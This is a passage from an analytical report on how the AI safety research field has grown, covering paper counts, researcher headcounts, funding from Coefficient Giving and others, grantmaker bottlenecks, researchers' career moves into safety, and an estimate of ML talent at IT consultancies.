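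The topics of safety papers also changed between 2020 and 2025. The share on interpretability and understanding fell from 56 to 33 per cent, and the share on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, fell from 18 to 1 per cent. The share on attacking, defending, restricting and testing models rose from 18 to 60 per cent.

The percentages don't show how much each topic grew. With only 34 safety papers in 2020, 56 per cent is 19 papers, while 33 per cent of the 2025 total is more than 400. Agent foundations stayed roughly the same size, with about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. It is also small in McAleese's table, where organisations he classed under agent foundations have only 8 of the 604 active technical FTEs. Most of the growth has been in experimental work on language models, which people trained in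 machine learning can take up fairly easily. A funder who wants more theorists can't assume that their numbers will grow in the same way.

Counts of conference papers also leave out a lot of safety research. Silva found only 11 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and two on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Yet METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, three organisations on McAleese's list that specialise in evaluations, have 100 technical FTEs between them. The conference data exclude workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of this work probably appears.

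### How broad definitions change the picture

Some researchers use the term "AI safety" much more broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023 and argued that AI safety is an extension of ordinary engineering safety. The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. A count based on a list of organisations concerned with advanced AI would miss most people who work on such problems.

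Roytburg and Miller (2025) also used a broad definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences for keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,874 papers that matched only their safety keywords. Their data did not include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

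Silva compared the two classifications using papers that appeared in both datasets. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, the narrower screen classed only 27 per cent as safety. It classed 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's broader study also counted 9,634 authors whose papers in the dataset were all about safety, about 16 times the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's list. Only 1,233 of them had published two or more of these papers. The other 87 per cent had published one, and many of them may have been students or minor contributors to someone else's project. The 1,233 repeat authors are a better guide to how many people have some experience of safety research, although some of them work on topics that many AI safety employers would consider irrelevant.

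### A rough machine learning elasticity

The machine learning elasticity is above 1 if safety has grown faster than machine learning and below 1 if it has grown more slowly. When both have changed a lot, it is better to calculate it with logarithms:

machine learning elasticity = ln(growth factor for safety) ÷ ln(growth factor for machine learning)

A growth factor is the final number divided by the starting number. If machine learning doubles and safety quadruples, the elasticity is 2.

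The total number of papers at Silva's ten conferences can stand in for the size of the machine learning workforce. That number grew 2.9-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 24 per cent a year, and 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, or 33 per cent a year. The more recent rate is within the range of 30 to 40 per cent a year that a commenter on McAleese's post estimated for capabilities research, based on staff numbers at AI companies and the growth in machine learning papers.

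| Measure of safety research | Years | Growth in safety | Growth in all papers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, assuming existing groups did not grow | 2022–2025 | ×1.6 | ×2.3 | 0.5 |
| Technical FTEs, from the headline totals | 2022–2025 | ×2.0 | ×2.3 | 0.8 |
| Technical FTEs, assuming the 2022 list was complete | 2022–2025 | ×2.7 | ×2.3 | 1.2 |
| Papers, broad definition | 2020–2025 | ×4.6 | ×2.9 | 1.4 |
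| Papers, narrow definition, initial screen | 2020–2025 | ×10 to ×11 | ×2.9 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Papers, narrow definition, final selection | 2020–2025 | ×38 | ×2.9 | 3.4 |

The figure for the initial screen is based on Silva's statement that the screen's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. This difference greatly reduces the growth factor because the final share was so low in 2020. Adding 1.5 points raises the 2020 share from 0.5 to 2 per cent, but the 2025 share only from 6.4 to 7.9 per cent.

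The broad estimate depends on assumptions about yearly growth, which Roytburg and Miller show only in a chart. About 27 per cent of their safety papers also count as safety under the narrow screen, so the estimate assumes that the broad definition adds three papers for every narrow one over the six years as a whole. If these additional papers were a constant share of all machine learning papers, the broad total would have grown from about 690 in 2020 to 3,190 in 2025, giving an elasticity of 1.4. If their number had stayed the same every year, the elasticity would be 0.7. Whether safety research has kept pace under a broad definition therefore depends on how fast fields such as robustness and explainability have grown.

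The headcount estimates are also uncertain because the number of papers may not grow at the same rate as the number of researchers. The number of accepted papers can rise because each researcher writes more or because conferences choose to accept more. If the machine learning workforce had grown by 20 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, instead of 33 per cent, the elasticity from the headline totals would be 1.3 instead of 0.8.

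### Why papers have grown faster than staff

In 2025 the ten conferences accepted about two safety papers, under the narrow definition, for every technical FTE on McAleese's list. His method implies that there were 154 technical FTEs in 2020, and so about one paper for every four or five of them. Even if there were only 50 in 2020, the number of papers per FTE would have tripled in five years.

A plausible explanation is that a growing share of safety papers comes from people not on the list, such as academics and company researchers who work on safety for part of their time. Some of them may have changed topic, while others may be doing much the same work on language models that they used to do on other systems. Safety researchers are unlikely to have become so much more productive, especially as many of the organisations on the list publish mainly outside these conferences.

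An academic who writes one paper on how to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules adds to the amount of safety research, but might not want a job in the field or be able to lead a project on another safety problem. The elasticities of 0.5 to 1.2 are therefore more relevant to the number of researchers in dedicated safety jobs. They are consistent with safety growing somewhat more slowly than machine learning or slightly faster. The higher figures from the narrow count of papers are better evidence that many people in machine learning can do at least some safety research when they choose to. Neither papers nor staff lists can show how many of them would take a permanent safety job.

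## Has more funding produced more researchers?

Annual funding for AI safety grew at least threefold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of technical researchers roughly doubled. Those figures imply a funding elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.6. But most of the extra money arrived in 2025, too late to have funded many of the researchers counted that year. Comparing headcount with funding a year earlier gives an elasticity of about 1.

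### How much money there has been

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

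McAleese, who made the headcount estimates, also wrote *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which adds up grants from the main funders and was last updated in January 2025. For later years, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, lists what each funder gave or expects to give, though many of its figures are guesses based on public statements. The table combines figures from both sources, in millions of dollars.

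| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other funders | Total | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | 48 a year | 7 a year | 55 a year | long-run averages |
| 2022 | 48 | 27 to 39 | 75 to 87 | average, plus FTX grants |
| 2023 | 46 | 44 | 90 | estimates from grant data |
| 2024, narrow count | 64 | 48 | 111 | estimates from grant data |
| 2024, broad count | 168 | 48 | 216 | Coefficient's own figure, others estimated |
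| 2025 | 351 | 141 | 492 | Coefficient's own figure, others estimated |
| 2026 | over 1,000 | 780 | about 1,800 | forecasts |

The early rows are the least certain. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million since 2017, including $46 million in 2023, and the table spreads the remainder evenly over the six earlier years. It does the same for two smaller funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

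The 2026 total depends heavily on two guesses. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had moved about $177 million by June, and the bulletin doubled this to estimate the full year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It had announced $130 million of grants by summer 2026, and the bulletin estimated $250 million for the year.

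Funding estimates differ as much because of definitions as because of missing data. For 2024, Coefficient's own total is 2.6 times McAleese's estimate of its grants. A recruitment post, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025), gives $40 million for the technical safety team alone in 2024 and over $130 million for 2025. An analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

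The table leaves out most government spending, though it includes grants from the US National Science Foundation, which planned to spend $10 million a year on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. The largest omission is the UK's £100 million commitment in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. A commenter on McAleese's overview noted that it was unclear how many years that money would cover.

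The table also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. In 2023, McAleese estimated what the teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a London startup, would cost if they were nonprofits. He multiplied the number of safety staff by average pay and doubled the result to cover other costs. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. He thought the estimate was probably too low because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

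### How much of it pays for people

Wages can be a small part of a research budget. Using tax returns, McAleese calculated that total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models. At an average wage of $200,000, a $10 million budget would employ 31 people at the first ratio and 15 at the second. Computing accounts for only part of the difference, since non-wage spending also includes offices, travel and events.

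Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money for computing and for higher salaries, either of which can increase a budget without adding staff. Suppose total funding triples but the share spent on staff falls from 60 to 40 per cent, so spending on staff only doubles. If headcount also doubles, the elasticity is 0.6 relative to total funding but 1 relative to spending on staff. Funders do not appear to publish this split, so the estimates below use total funding. If computing's share has grown, these estimates understate how strongly headcount responds to spending on staff.

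### A rough funding elasticity

The growth in technical headcount between 2022 and 2025 was somewhere between 1.6-fold and 2.7-fold, depending on how many groups McAleese's earlier list missed. The headline totals in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give a doubling. Dividing the logarithm of each growth factor by the logarithm of funding growth gives these elasticities:

| Funding measure | Growth in funding | If headcount grew ×1.6 | If headcount grew ×2.0 | If headcount grew ×2.7 |
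|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical grants, 2022–2025 | ×5.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All funding, 2022–2025, adjusted for definitions | ×3.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All funding a year earlier, 2021–2024, narrow count | ×2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The first row starts from about $25 million of technical grants in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, who then led that team, gave this estimate in *New roles on my team*, an October 2023 recruitment post. The second row multiplies Coefficient's 2022 figure by 2.6, the ratio of the broad count to the narrow count for 2024, so that both years use roughly the same definition.

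The third row probably reflects timing most realistically. A group that wins a grant needs months to recruit, and many grants cover several years. Coefficient's recent commitments include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting such grants in full in the year of the decision overstates how much the recipients have had to spend.

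If headcount doubled, as the headline figures suggest, the elasticity lies between 0.4 and 1.0. Uncertainty about headcount widens that range to between 0.3 and 1.4. The money may not have caused the growth, since news about AI can attract donors and recruits at the same time. The headcount also includes people whom philanthropy does not pay. Companies employed about 15 per cent of the technical researchers on McAleese's list, and the UK AI Security Institute employed another 8 per cent. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute now advertises over 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's 2025 figure, although some of them may be engineers in supporting roles.

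The jump in funding in 2026 should be a better test. If the forecasts in the first table are right, funding will have grown 3.6-fold in a year. An elasticity of 0.4 would eventually turn 604 technical researchers into about 1,000, and an elasticity of 1 would produce about 2,200. At the growth rates of 2022 to 2025, there would be about 800 to 1,200 by autumn 2027 anyway. Only a count well above that range would suggest that the new money had greatly accelerated hiring.

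### The collapse of FTX's grants

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange it depended on, FTX, went bankrupt. McAleese estimated that it gave about $20 million to AI safety projects by June and $32 million by August. It funded about 4 per cent of its applicants. Many recipients of later grants had to return them.

The loss was large for a field with total funding of around $80 million a year, but there does not seem to be a headcount from 2023 that could show whether the number of researchers fell. Nor is it clear that total funding fell, because SFF's AI safety grants rose to about $30 million in 2023, from an average of about $6 million a year before that. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a forum post on charitable funding, also lists four new funders that planned to give $8.5–9.7 million in one year.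 Some of this was for other causes, and it is unclear from the post how much of it was additional money.

FTX's collapse had presumably left some good projects without support, yet by October 2023 Cotra had recommended only about as much in technical grants at Open Philanthropy as in all of 2022. She thought her team could "pretty readily double or more" its grants if it had more staff to evaluate them. The money available therefore did not determine how much reached researchers, at least in the short run.

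### Open calls for research proposals

An open call shows how many people are willing to do safety research if someone pays for it. Where figures exist, the largest recent calls received far more proposals than they funded.

| Call | Money | Applications | Number or share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants, from December 2023 | $10 million | unknown | under 2% |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call, 2025 | about $40 million planned | unknown | unknown |
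| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | up to £4 million | over 300 | 20 projects |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | over 800 | 60 projects |

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, describes a grant to an established computer vision group. It paid for a doctoral student's research on how language models work internally. The project was new, but the student already had a plan for it, so he may well have worked on the subject without the grant.

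Open Philanthropy's call for proposals covered 21 research areas and required only a 300-word expression of interest. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was. The funder's *A Call for AI Safety Research* encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and claimed that many researchers had moved into safety in recent years and done useful work. Open Philanthropy's technical grants more than tripled in 2025, which suggests that it found plenty to fund. But that total includes grants to existing organisations, so it doesn't show how many newcomers the call attracted.

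The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and foundations. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the fullest account of any of these selections. Proposals came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans before experts reviewed them. About 7 per cent of all applicants won a grant, compared with 59 per cent of those shortlisted. The shortlist is a better guide to the number of serious proposals than the total, since the first stage removed irrelevant or impractical ones.

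More money increased the number of projects in this case. The fund started with just over £15 million and later grew to £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution would pay for additional projects that the institute had already vetted. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution covers about 12 projects, and the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 of the 60 projects.

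It is less clear how many researchers the grants added. The institute invited people who had never considered alignment, and its recipients include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who study incentives and information. Other recipients already worked in the field. LawZero is a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who shares a grant with the physicist Eva Silverstein, was among the interpretability researchers in an earlier list of Open Philanthropy alignment grants worth $15.7 million. None of these funders appears to have published how many recipients were new to safety, or whether they stayed after their grants ended.

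The institute announced that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but the fund's website now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Such gaps could weaken the long-run effect of a funding call, because an academic who takes on a doctoral student for four years needs to know whether there will be money after the first grant.

### The new donors of 2026

Coefficient recently gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, so his move did not add a research lead to the field, although the people he hires may be new to it. Coefficient also recently gave $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute succeeds, it will add researchers who would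 otherwise have worked on something else.

Much larger sums may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in assets intended for philanthropy, according to a September 2026 article in TNW, a technology news site. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion across all causes, but much of the wealth depends on the value of AI companies.

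A forecasting model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, illustrates how slowly the field might absorb such money. In the model, donors want to give 31 times the 2025 level in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only 4.2 times that level, or $0.92 billion. The field's capacity does not catch up with what donors want to give until 2033. However, the model's starting figure for 2025, $0.22 billion, is less than half of the total in the table above, and Coefficient alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the model's limit for the whole field in 2028. Either the field can absorb money faster than the model assumes, or funders are committing it faster than recipients can use it well.

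### Is money or people scarcer?

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers had the money and a clear need for staff but found applicants "not at our bar". He said a growing organisation must ask whether each recruit is good enough to justify the extra management. Kidd runs a training programme, so a shortage of skilled people strengthens the case for his work, but MATS's interviews with employers also suggest a shortage.

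Other people in the field describe a shortage of money. The writer Scott Alexander, who has helped SFF choose grants, replied to Coefficient's hiring notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that he thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the last year, although perhaps not at that level. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander reported that his own grants programme had received 654 applications and made 42 grants across all causes. His reasons for rejecting good ideas included too little money and too little time to evaluate them.

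Rejected applicants have also questioned whether talent is scarce. Coefficient extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, but it later told unsuccessful candidates that it had received over 1,500 applications. One of them doubted that so many applicants could include fewer than ten qualified people for each post. Coefficient had explained that it leaves posts empty when candidates fall below its bar, partly because managers have little time to supervise them. Several commenters thought that hiring slightly weaker candidates would be better than leaving millions of dollars unspent. These jobs were for grantmakers, not researchers, but Kidd's hiring managers face the same argument.

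Whether people are scarce depends on the standard employers set. McAleese suggested asking whether the field would gain more from one additional talented person or from that person's salary. The money is worth more if an employer can easily hire someone just as good, and the person is worth more if the money would otherwise go unspent. For a junior post with hundreds of competent applicants, the salary may well be worth more, while for a research lead the person almost certainly is. An organisation can therefore reject many capable juniors for lack of money or supervision while it searches for a senior researcher whose salary it could easily pay.

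### The people who give out the money

Even with good researchers and enough money, someone has to decide which projects to fund. Open Philanthropy wrote in a late 2025 job description, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), that its technical team had only three grantmakers. With over $130 million to give that year, each was responsible for about $43 million. They had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, and more staff might have let them reopen the 2025 call for proposals and keep it open longer.

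Suppose a funder has $100 million and receives 200 proposals for $1 million each, half of them good. If its staff can investigate only 60 and cannot tell in advance which are good, they will find and fund about 30 good ones, leaving about 70 good proposals unfunded and about $70 million unspent. The applicants will reasonably conclude that money is scarce, but the funder will see that it has too few grantmakers and that more donations would not produce more researchers.

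In its reply to Alexander, Coefficient gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. Coefficient's staff might not have time to review it soon, or they might have funded it recently and be unable to check every new request. The organisation might want money from other donors so as not to depend on Coefficient, or it might have good uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's standard. The first two reasons result from a shortage of grantmakers' time, while the last is a judgement about the value of the work.

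One commenter on the notice doubted that grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the relevant comparison is with everyone who could work in AI safety if they had funding. The funders listed in the bulletin have about 109 full-time staff working on AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient, although not all of them evaluate grants. The ratio alone cannot show whether grantmakers are scarce, because some grants take far more work than others. A renewal may need only a quick review, but Coefficient also looks for gaps in the field and recruits founders to start new organisations. Another commenter argued that the case for more grantmakers depends mainly on whether this approach works, and had seen no convincing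 evidence that it does.

Recent changes at Coefficient suggest that slow decisions had held back some of the money. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the decision on Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, after these changes. But some of the increase came from larger grants, and Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its work.

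Larger grants save staff time because a $20 million grant doesn't take 100 times as much work to assess as a $200,000 one. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million date from 2026 (counting all global catastrophic risks, not only AI). Large grants favour organisations that grantmakers already know. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has typically given individuals about $25,000 to learn new skills or start independent research, has not grown with the rest of the funding. McAleese estimated that it gave about $4 million to AI safety in 2024, but the bulletin puts its current giving at about $3 million a year and warns of delays. Two new programmes may help smaller applicants in 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, plans about $4 million of quick grants, and Lightcone Commons plans to give about $20 million over several rounds. Together they would account for little more than 1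 per cent of that year's expected funding.

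## Did machine learning researchers move into safety after 2022?

Many machine learning researchers have worked on safety topics since 2022, but few seem to have left other jobs to work on safety full-time. Nobody appears to have published a count of these moves. On McAleese's headline figures, technical safety staff grew by about 300 between 2022 and 2025. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. Even if all 300 had come from that group, they would make up only 1.5 per cent of it. The true number of moves could be higher, because some recruits replaced people who left, or lower, because some came straight from university.

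### What changed after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much safety research still concerned systems that did not exist. A researcher studying whether a capable AI system would mislead its overseers could write a theoretical argument or experiment on a small game-playing program, but had few general-purpose systems to test. Language models made such questions much easier to study because they respond to ordinary written instructions and companies sell access to them cheaply. Some developers also publish the models themselves, so a graduate student can examine how they work inside.

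These experiments also use skills that machine learning researchers already have. Myers found that biomedical scientists needed large sums to change their research topics even slightly, so making safety research more like ordinary machine learning could attract more researchers than a moderate increase in grants.

Safety also became more respectable. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people react to a religious recruiter. She now describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" and says that universities have no shortage of students for it.

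Senior researchers helped to change AI safety's reputation. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

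### Who moved

Bengio changed his research as well as his public position, and later founded LawZero. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks rather than to start a safety research group. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, joined OpenAI in 2024 and has worked on safety there. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, also went to OpenAI to work on safety, but he announced his move in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Barak and Aaronson kept their university posts, which made the move less risky and easier to reverse.

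Lists of prominent names can exaggerate the number of new entrants. Krueger now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but he was already a safety researcher before 2022. The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included eminent computer scientists such as Andrew Yao and Dawn Song. Helping to write a list of research priorities shows interest but takes much less time than running a safety research group.

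A professor who changes topic can bring a group of students along, and some groups have moved this way. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics in natural language processing had taken up mechanistic interpretability. They joked that the reasons were students who needed advisers, funders who needed people to give money to, and free pizza. If they are right, money attracted established researchers to a safety topic, although its effect is hard to separate from that of student demand.

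It is also hard to tell how much of this work was new. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the internal workings of language models for years, and some complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept rediscovering their methods. When one of these older groups starts calling its work safety research, the number of safety papers rises even if the group would have done much the same work anyway. Silva's paper counts can't distinguish such groups from researchers who changed direction.

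Labelling existing work as safety research can still affect the supply of researchers. Someone who has always studied how language models work internally may never have considered a job at a safety organisation, but may consider one after meeting its staff or reading their papers. Such people may also leave when research fashions change. Google DeepMind has already pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer.

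### What machine learning researchers want

AI Impacts asks researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. It defines this as research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which ran from June to August 2022, 69 per cent answered "more" or "much more", up from 49 per cent in 2016. The share was 70 per cent in its October 2023 survey and 72 per cent in its December 2024 survey.

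Most of the increase in support for safety research therefore came before ChatGPT. Support hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while the number of safety papers grew several times over, so changing opinions about the importance of safety can't explain much of that growth. Easier experiments, new funding and demand from students are more likely explanations.

The 2024 survey's results were not published until September 2026, the longest delay of any of the surveys. About 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. People who care about AI's effects may have been more willing to answer, but researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

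Respondents can support safety research without wanting to do it themselves. Safety papers made up 6.4 per cent of Silva's conference papers in 2025, and McAleese's 604 technical staff equal about 3 per cent of the number of people AI Impacts invited. These comparisons are loose, since many safety researchers don't publish at those venues, but both figures are far below the 72 per cent.

Respondents may also have had different kinds of safety research in mind. In the same survey, 83 per cent thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone who wants more work on detecting faked videos would not necessarily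 want a job studying whether AI systems deceive their developers.

Many researchers take extreme risks seriously, even if other problems worry them more. The median respondent in December 2024 put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. So few interviews can't show how common that view is in the profession, but they show that some of the people best able to do safety research already consider the problem urgent.

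### Why concern rarely leads to a career change

Doubts about the problem are one reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. It found that 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

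Better information might therefore persuade more people to enter the field. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read and think about the subject. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports a similar pattern, in which researchers who had thought more about the social effects of very advanced AI favoured safety research more strongly.

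Moving can be expensive for those who are convinced. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about mid-career recruits, points out that the usual way into the field is a fellowship designed for beginners. An established professional would have to give up a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no guarantee of a stable post afterwards, while a recent graduate has much less to lose.

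*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, law, communications and other fields, so their difficulties may not apply fully to machine learning researchers, who already have the main technical skills. But a machine learning professor also has to consider students midway through their degrees and grants for work on other subjects.

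Academic careers create further obstacles. Professors and doctoral students need publications, but many safety researchers outside universities post their results on forums because conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Krueger had earlier found that safety researchers outside academia gave other reasons for not publishing at conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. A junior academic who did not publish at conferences would find it harder to get a permanent university post.

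Moving to a company has its own risks. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that this influenced which projects researchers chose. Someone who spends several years at a company may have few publications to show a university. Researchers who stay in academia can choose their own questions, but many believe they need a company job to study the most advanced models. US federal agencies have also shown little interest in funding alignment research.

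Location is another barrier, since the field is mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers there often live near one another and hear about jobs through friends. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research group called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. An experienced researcher in another city may have to move and build contacts that a much less experienced local candidate already has.

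Arkose, a nonprofit, tried to help experienced people past some of these obstacles. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, 179 of whom it found by emailing people with papers at the three largest machine learning conferences. About half gave feedback straight after the call, and 78 per cent of those, roughly 126 people, said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. They made up about 41 per cent of everyone who had a call.

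A faster start might mean reading a paper or applying for a job. Arkose's closing announcement gave no figures for career changes, and a commenter asked for them. Arkose closed because it could not raise money, after applying to all the major funders of such work. The funders gave little explanation, but Arkose guessed that they might worry about clumsy outreach putting senior people off. Without records of what people did after their calls, it's impossible to say how many researchers the field lost when Arkose closed.

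### Hiring machine learning skills from consultancies

Funders can avoid some of these switching costs by hiring a company whose staff already know machine learning. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many suitable people work at IT consultancies, which carry out technical projects for other organisations. Coefficient Giving paid for the study and planned to fund two-month alignment projects at firms that did well.

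The team gathered company names from a business database, the affiliations on research papers, web searches and personal contacts. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning consulting, which together had about 3.27 million employees. They then looked for people with demanding technical skills, such as training a language model from scratch, turning a written method into working code and finding out why a model's training had gone wrong.

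The team could not read millions of CVs by hand, so it tested automatic methods on a sample. Two people rated 585 LinkedIn profiles, of which 153 met the standard. The sample included profiles from AI companies and safety organisations to ensure there were enough good examples. The team used the ratings to measure the errors of three keyword searches and three language models. It then combined all six methods in a statistical model that allowed for their tendency to make the same mistakes.

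The central estimate was 1,121 qualified people, or about one in every 2,900 employees, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165. The team found no qualified people at 126 firms, and 81 firms had almost four-fifths of the estimated total.

| Size of firm | Number of firms | Estimated qualified staff | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 employees | 284 | 166 | 2.6% |
| 100 to 999 | 76 | 398 | 1.7% |
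| 1,000 to 9,999 | 23 | 154 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 401 | about 0.01% |

The figure for the largest firms is especially uncertain. The combined method correctly accepted 79 per cent of qualified people but also wrongly accepted 7.4 per cent of everyone else. Before examining the data, the team assumed that about 0.1 per cent of staff at these firms were qualified. Among 100,000 employees, the method would then accept 79 of the 100 qualified people and about 7,400 unqualified people, so only about 1 per cent of those accepted would be qualified. The model corrects for this, but a small mistake about the error rate or the starting assumption could change the result greatly. At firms with under 100 employees, where the team assumed 10 per cent were qualified, more than half of those accepted would be qualified.

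The estimate could also be too low. When Schons and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic, it identified only nine of 2,000 employees as qualified, which they called implausible. They attributed the result to assumptions that suited consultancies but not AI companies, and to the lack of language model ratings for Anthropic's staff. They searched only in English and relied on LinkedIn, so they probably missed people in countries where fewer professionals use it. Their definition may also have left out competent engineers with somewhat different skills.

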